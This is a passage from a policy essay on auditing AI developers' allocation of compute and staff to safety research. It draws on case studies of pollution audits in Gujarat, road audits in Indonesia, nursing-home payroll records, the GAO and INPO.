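The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy probably mattered, because reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, at the start of the second year. Duflo and colleagues caution that the study lasted only two years and that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

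An audit of AI resources could copy most of the package. A fund could assign the auditor, and a second team could reclassify one in five of the projects she had labelled as safety research. Paying her for accuracy would be riskier, because reviewers can honestly disagree about whether instruction training is safety research, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get about the same number. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would encourage the auditor to guess what it will say.

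### What a certain audit can deter

The Gujarat plants knew they would be audited every year. In Indonesia, villages that received government money for a road had about a 4% chance of being audited by government auditors. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied the effect of raising that chance to nearly 100%.

The experiment covered 608 villages in Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village grant was about $8,800. After the villages received their allocations but before they bought materials, Olken had 283 of them told that auditors would definitely come. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug core samples to see how much rock and sand they contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting estimate of each road's cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

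In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, about 28% of the spending was missing. The promise of an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical grant. Officials knew about the audit before they spent the money, so it could change their behaviour before the auditors had found anything. An AI developer that knew an audit was coming might likewise give its safety team more chips before the auditors arrived.

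However, almost 20% of spending was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors' findings were mostly about procedure and rarely strong enough to prove a crime. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so the main threat was embarrassment when the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. An AI developer that knows it will be audited may similarly be confident that the auditor will check whether each safety project has a signed form, but not whether the project's code is used to train the next product.

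Audits may also have shifted some of the corruption into hiring, since officials in audited villages gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives. If an AI auditor checked only compute, a developer could leave the safety team's GPUs alone but borrow its researchers for a product launch.

Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects themselves. He had hundreds of invitations handed out for the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. This raised attendance by about 40%, but total missing spending did not fall measurably. Anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed all of the forms without the village government's involvement. An auditor who surveys safety researchers should therefore send the survey to them directly, not through their managers.

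*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a working paper that builds on the same experiment, found that more participation did greatly reduce missing spending in villages without an audit, but the effect disappeared in villages with one. The paper argues that people make less effort to monitor a project when they expect a credible auditor to do it. If employees of AI developers react the same way, an outside audit could reduce the number of concerns they raise themselves. The paper's result depends on splitting one experiment into smaller groups, so it is less secure than Olken's main finding.

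### Payroll records instead of self-reports

American nursing homes used to report their own staffing to the government for only the two weeks or so before each annual inspection. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which pays for much of the country's nursing-home care, now requires records for every day of the year. CMS has collected these payroll-based records since 2016 and used them in its public star ratings since April 2018, according to VUMC's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Homes must list hours by type of worker and separate their own employees from agency staff, according to *Examination of Staffing Shortages at US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

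Kaiser Health News found in 2018 that staffing was lower under the new method in about seven out of ten nursing homes, with an average decrease of 12%. *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) examined a year of payroll records from April 2017. More than half of the homes reached the staffing level that CMS expected of them on less than 20% of days, according to Lagasse in *New data resource reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes*.

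Geng and colleagues also found that staffing rose before and during the annual inspections and dropped afterwards. The old self-reports had covered the period just before inspectors arrived, so a home could fill in the form truthfully and still give a misleading picture of the rest of the year. An AI developer could do the same by returning borrowed researchers to the safety team for the two weeks when an auditor counts them. The auditor can prevent this by checking randomly chosen weeks that have already passed, since the company can no longer change who worked on what.

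Daily records also show staffing gaps that an average hides. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) tracked about 15,650 homes and found an average of 3.85 hours of care per resident per day, with staffing about 17% lower at weekends. At those rates, a home with 100 residents would provide about 405 hours of care on a weekday and 336 on a Saturday or Sunday. For registered nurses, the most highly trained group, the weekend drop was 38%.

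*Daily Variation in Nursing Home Staffing and Its Association With Quality Measures* (Mukamel, Saliba and colleagues, 2022) compared a ranking of 13,339 homes by average staffing with a ranking by how much staffing varied from day to day. The two rankings had little in common. A quarterly average of 55 full-time equivalents on an AI safety team could likewise mean 55 every month, or 80 in April and May and 5 in June. In the second case, most of the team could be missing when a new model most needs testing.

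The payroll reform clearly improved what the public knew, though it is less clear whether it led homes to employ more nurses. In July 2018 CMS penalized almost 1,400 homes with its lowest staffing rating because they had too many days without a registered nurse or had not supplied records it could verify. But the figures from before and after the reform measure different things, so comparing them cannot show whether staffing rose. To learn whether an audit changes an AI developer's staffing, researchers should collect payroll-based figures for at least a few months before the audit begins.

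### Advice to whoever controls the money

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It has about 3,500 staff and wide access to agencies' records, but it cannot order an agency to do anything. By law, the head of an agency must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about GAO's recommendations, normally within 180 days.

Agencies eventually implement most of GAO's recommendations. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* reports that agencies had implemented 77% of past recommendations, up from 70% the year before. Most of that rise probably comes from a change in method. In 2025, GAO began measuring implementation after five years instead of four, because agencies were taking longer to deal with complex problems. Its historical data show that the extra year typically adds about four percentage points, which leaves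 about three of the seven unexplained. Even with the extra year, the rate was below GAO's target of 80%.

Measuring over a longer period can make the implementation rate look even higher. GAO also says that agencies have implemented about 84% of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations it has made since 2010. Agencies have had well over a decade to act on some of these. An auditor of AI developers would need to set a much shorter deadline in advance, because developers release several major models a year.

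The rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. Suppose an auditor tells a developer to improve nine forms and to give its safety team another 1,000 GPUs. The company could fix the forms, refuse the GPUs and claim it had implemented 90% of her recommendations. She would do better to report recommendations about resources separately, with the number of GPUs or people each involves.

Some agencies don't act on important audit recommendations. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reports that NASA made no progress in a year on four recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities. Agency leaders probably know about such recommendations, because GAO sends letters about them to the heads of departments and agencies, including 31 in fiscal 2025.

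GAO's advice can have more force when Congress acts on it, because Congress can refuse to fund a programme. In May 2024 GAO reported that the Navy had started building the first of a new class of frigates before finishing the design, which had caused long delays. In July it gave congressional staff an assessment of whether the Navy could realistically buy a seventh ship in 2025. The following March, Congress gave the programme about $1 billion less than the Navy had requested, the cost of one ship.

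An AI developer's nearest equivalent to Congress is its board, so an auditor who reported only to the chief executive would lose this advantage.

GAO counts the frigate money among the $62.7 billion of financial benefits it claims for fiscal 2025. It requires its staff to document a causal link between their work and each benefit, and it takes most of the estimates from outside sources. But it cannot show what Congress would have done without its advice. Some members may have wanted to cut the ship anyway and used GAO's advice to justify it.

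### Peer review backed by insurers and regulators

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Its members fund it through fees. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants visits each nuclear plant, watches the operators and compares their work with the industry's best practice. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5, but it cannot fine a company or shut down a reactor.

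INPO's influence comes partly from insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns jointly, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry a large amount of property insurance, so a company that lost its INPO membership could also lose coverage it uses to meet that requirement.

Chief executives of nuclear utilities also judge each other. Political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave each chief executive its findings in person and revealed the plants' grades at an annual meeting of all the executives. An executive with a poor grade sat among colleagues who knew that an accident at his plant could also close theirs.

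This pressure was not always enough. In March 1987 the federal regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the company had not fixed the problems. In January 1988, with the plant still closed, INPO sent the company a report that severely criticised its management. Within a few months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had agreed to retire early. INPO's criticism seems to have had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

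Over INPO's first two decades, American nuclear plants raised their output from about 56% of what they could have generated at full power in 1980 to about 88% in 2000. INPO doesn't account for all of this gain. Federal regulation became stricter after Three Mile Island, and in the late 1990s many plants began selling electricity in competitive markets. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that competition and the sale of plants to larger owners had raised operating performance by about 10%. Because every company joined INPO, there are no unreviewed plants for comparison.

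Higher electricity output doesn't prove that a nuclear plant is safe. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over several years, despite reviews by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and inspections by the regulator.

INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. This may make staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it means outsiders cannot check whether a company has acted on the reports. Confidential reports to a group of chief executives could be useful for AI too, but they would not help customers or the public unless the auditor also published the main conclusions.

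### How the five cases compare

| Case | Who paid | Could the auditor command? | Sanction behind the audit | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat pollution audits, after the reform | A central fund | No | The regulator could fine a plant, close it or cut its power | False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and average pollution fell, but compliance hardly rose |
| Indonesian road audits | The government | No | Public embarrassment, repayment and, rarely, prosecution | Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points |
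| US nursing-home payroll records | Homes compiled the records and the government checked them | The government could enforce its care rules, but a rating could not order a home to hire | A lower public rating | Staffing figures became more accurate, with no clear evidence of more staff |
| GAO | Congress | No | Congress could change a budget or a law | Agencies implemented 77% of recommendations within about five years |
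| INPO | The nuclear companies | No | Higher premiums, pressure from other chief executives and a regulator that could close plants | Plants performed better, but INPO's contribution is unknown |

Paying auditors independently made a large difference in Gujarat, but INPO's members pay for their own reviews. The important safeguard may be that an individual nuclear company cannot choose a more lenient reviewer. AI developers could likewise pay into a shared fund for evaluators without being able to choose their own.

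### Records in place of improvement

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, criticised the faith that governments and companies place in audits. He argued that auditors often examine the system an organisation uses to control its work, rather than the work itself, because the system leaves records. An organisation can then satisfy its auditors by producing good records, and everyone feels reassured whether or not the work has improved.

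Power described two ways audits can go wrong. In one, an organisation sets up an office to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. An AI developer could hire six people to give every project a safety code and a written justification, while its managers continued to allocate chips as they did last year. In the other, the audit makes the work itself worse. A safety researcher might drop a difficult year-long study of deception and run five small experiments instead, because each would produce a neat report by the end of the quarter.

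His book is mainly an argument drawn from British companies and public services, and doesn't measure how often these things happen. The old Gujarat system fits his argument very well, though. Auditors filed reports with detailed readings, many of them false, and the regulator gave the reports only a formal review because it considered them useless. The Indonesian auditors' procedural findings also fit, as does the office rent that Chinese companies relabelled as research to qualify for a tax cut.

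But the Gujarat reform shows that audits can avoid this problem. Its extra records came from engineers who returned to the plant and measured the pollution again, and actual pollution fell. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a blind review of sampled projects. A more elaborate fortnightly report would not replace that review, and could make matters worse if writing it took up the safety team's time.

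### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

The biggest difference between these audits and an audit of an AI developer is in what the auditors can measure. The Gujarat engineers could test waste water and Olken's engineers could dig up part of a road, so both had a fairly objective figure to compare with the official one. An auditor can similarly count an AI developer's chips, but can't measure how much of the chips' computing went to safety research. The 80% fall in false readings is therefore better evidence of what an audit could do for a company's reported compute total than for its reported safety share.

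Nursing-home staffing is also simpler than research staffing. An extra nurse on a Sunday can look after residents that day, but an extra safety researcher may do a year of good work on an idea that fails. CMS can set expected nursing hours based on how much care residents need, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for how many alignment researchers a new model needs.

There are also far fewer AI developers. Duflo and colleagues had 473 plants, so they could assign auditors at random and compare the averages of two large groups. With five or six frontier developers, one company's decision to release a product could outweigh any effect of the audits. Random assignment would also be harder in practice, because a new auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for longer than a year may be better in complex settings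 like financial auditing.

Audits in these fields also had firmer legal support. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had the water or electricity cut off at about 10% of the plants, so an honest report could lead to serious penalties. Even so, around three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year. Some were exempt or had closed, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audit. If outside audits of AI resources remain voluntary, the developers with the most to hide will find it even easier to avoid them.

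The sums are also very different. In the Indonesian villages, the audits recovered about $700 per road, and neighbours' disapproval may have been enough to make officials give that up. Embarrassment alone is unlikely to make a large AI developer reallocate billions of dollars' worth of compute.

INPO worked in an industry where companies had unusually strong reasons to help each other. In INPO's early years, most of them sold electricity in their own territories and did not compete for customers, so a company lost nothing when another's plant became safer. A serious accident at any reactor would also have hurt them all. AI developers face a similar shared risk, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for everyone. But they compete directly for customers, researchers and investors, so they have much less reason than the nuclear companies had to help a struggling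 rival improve.
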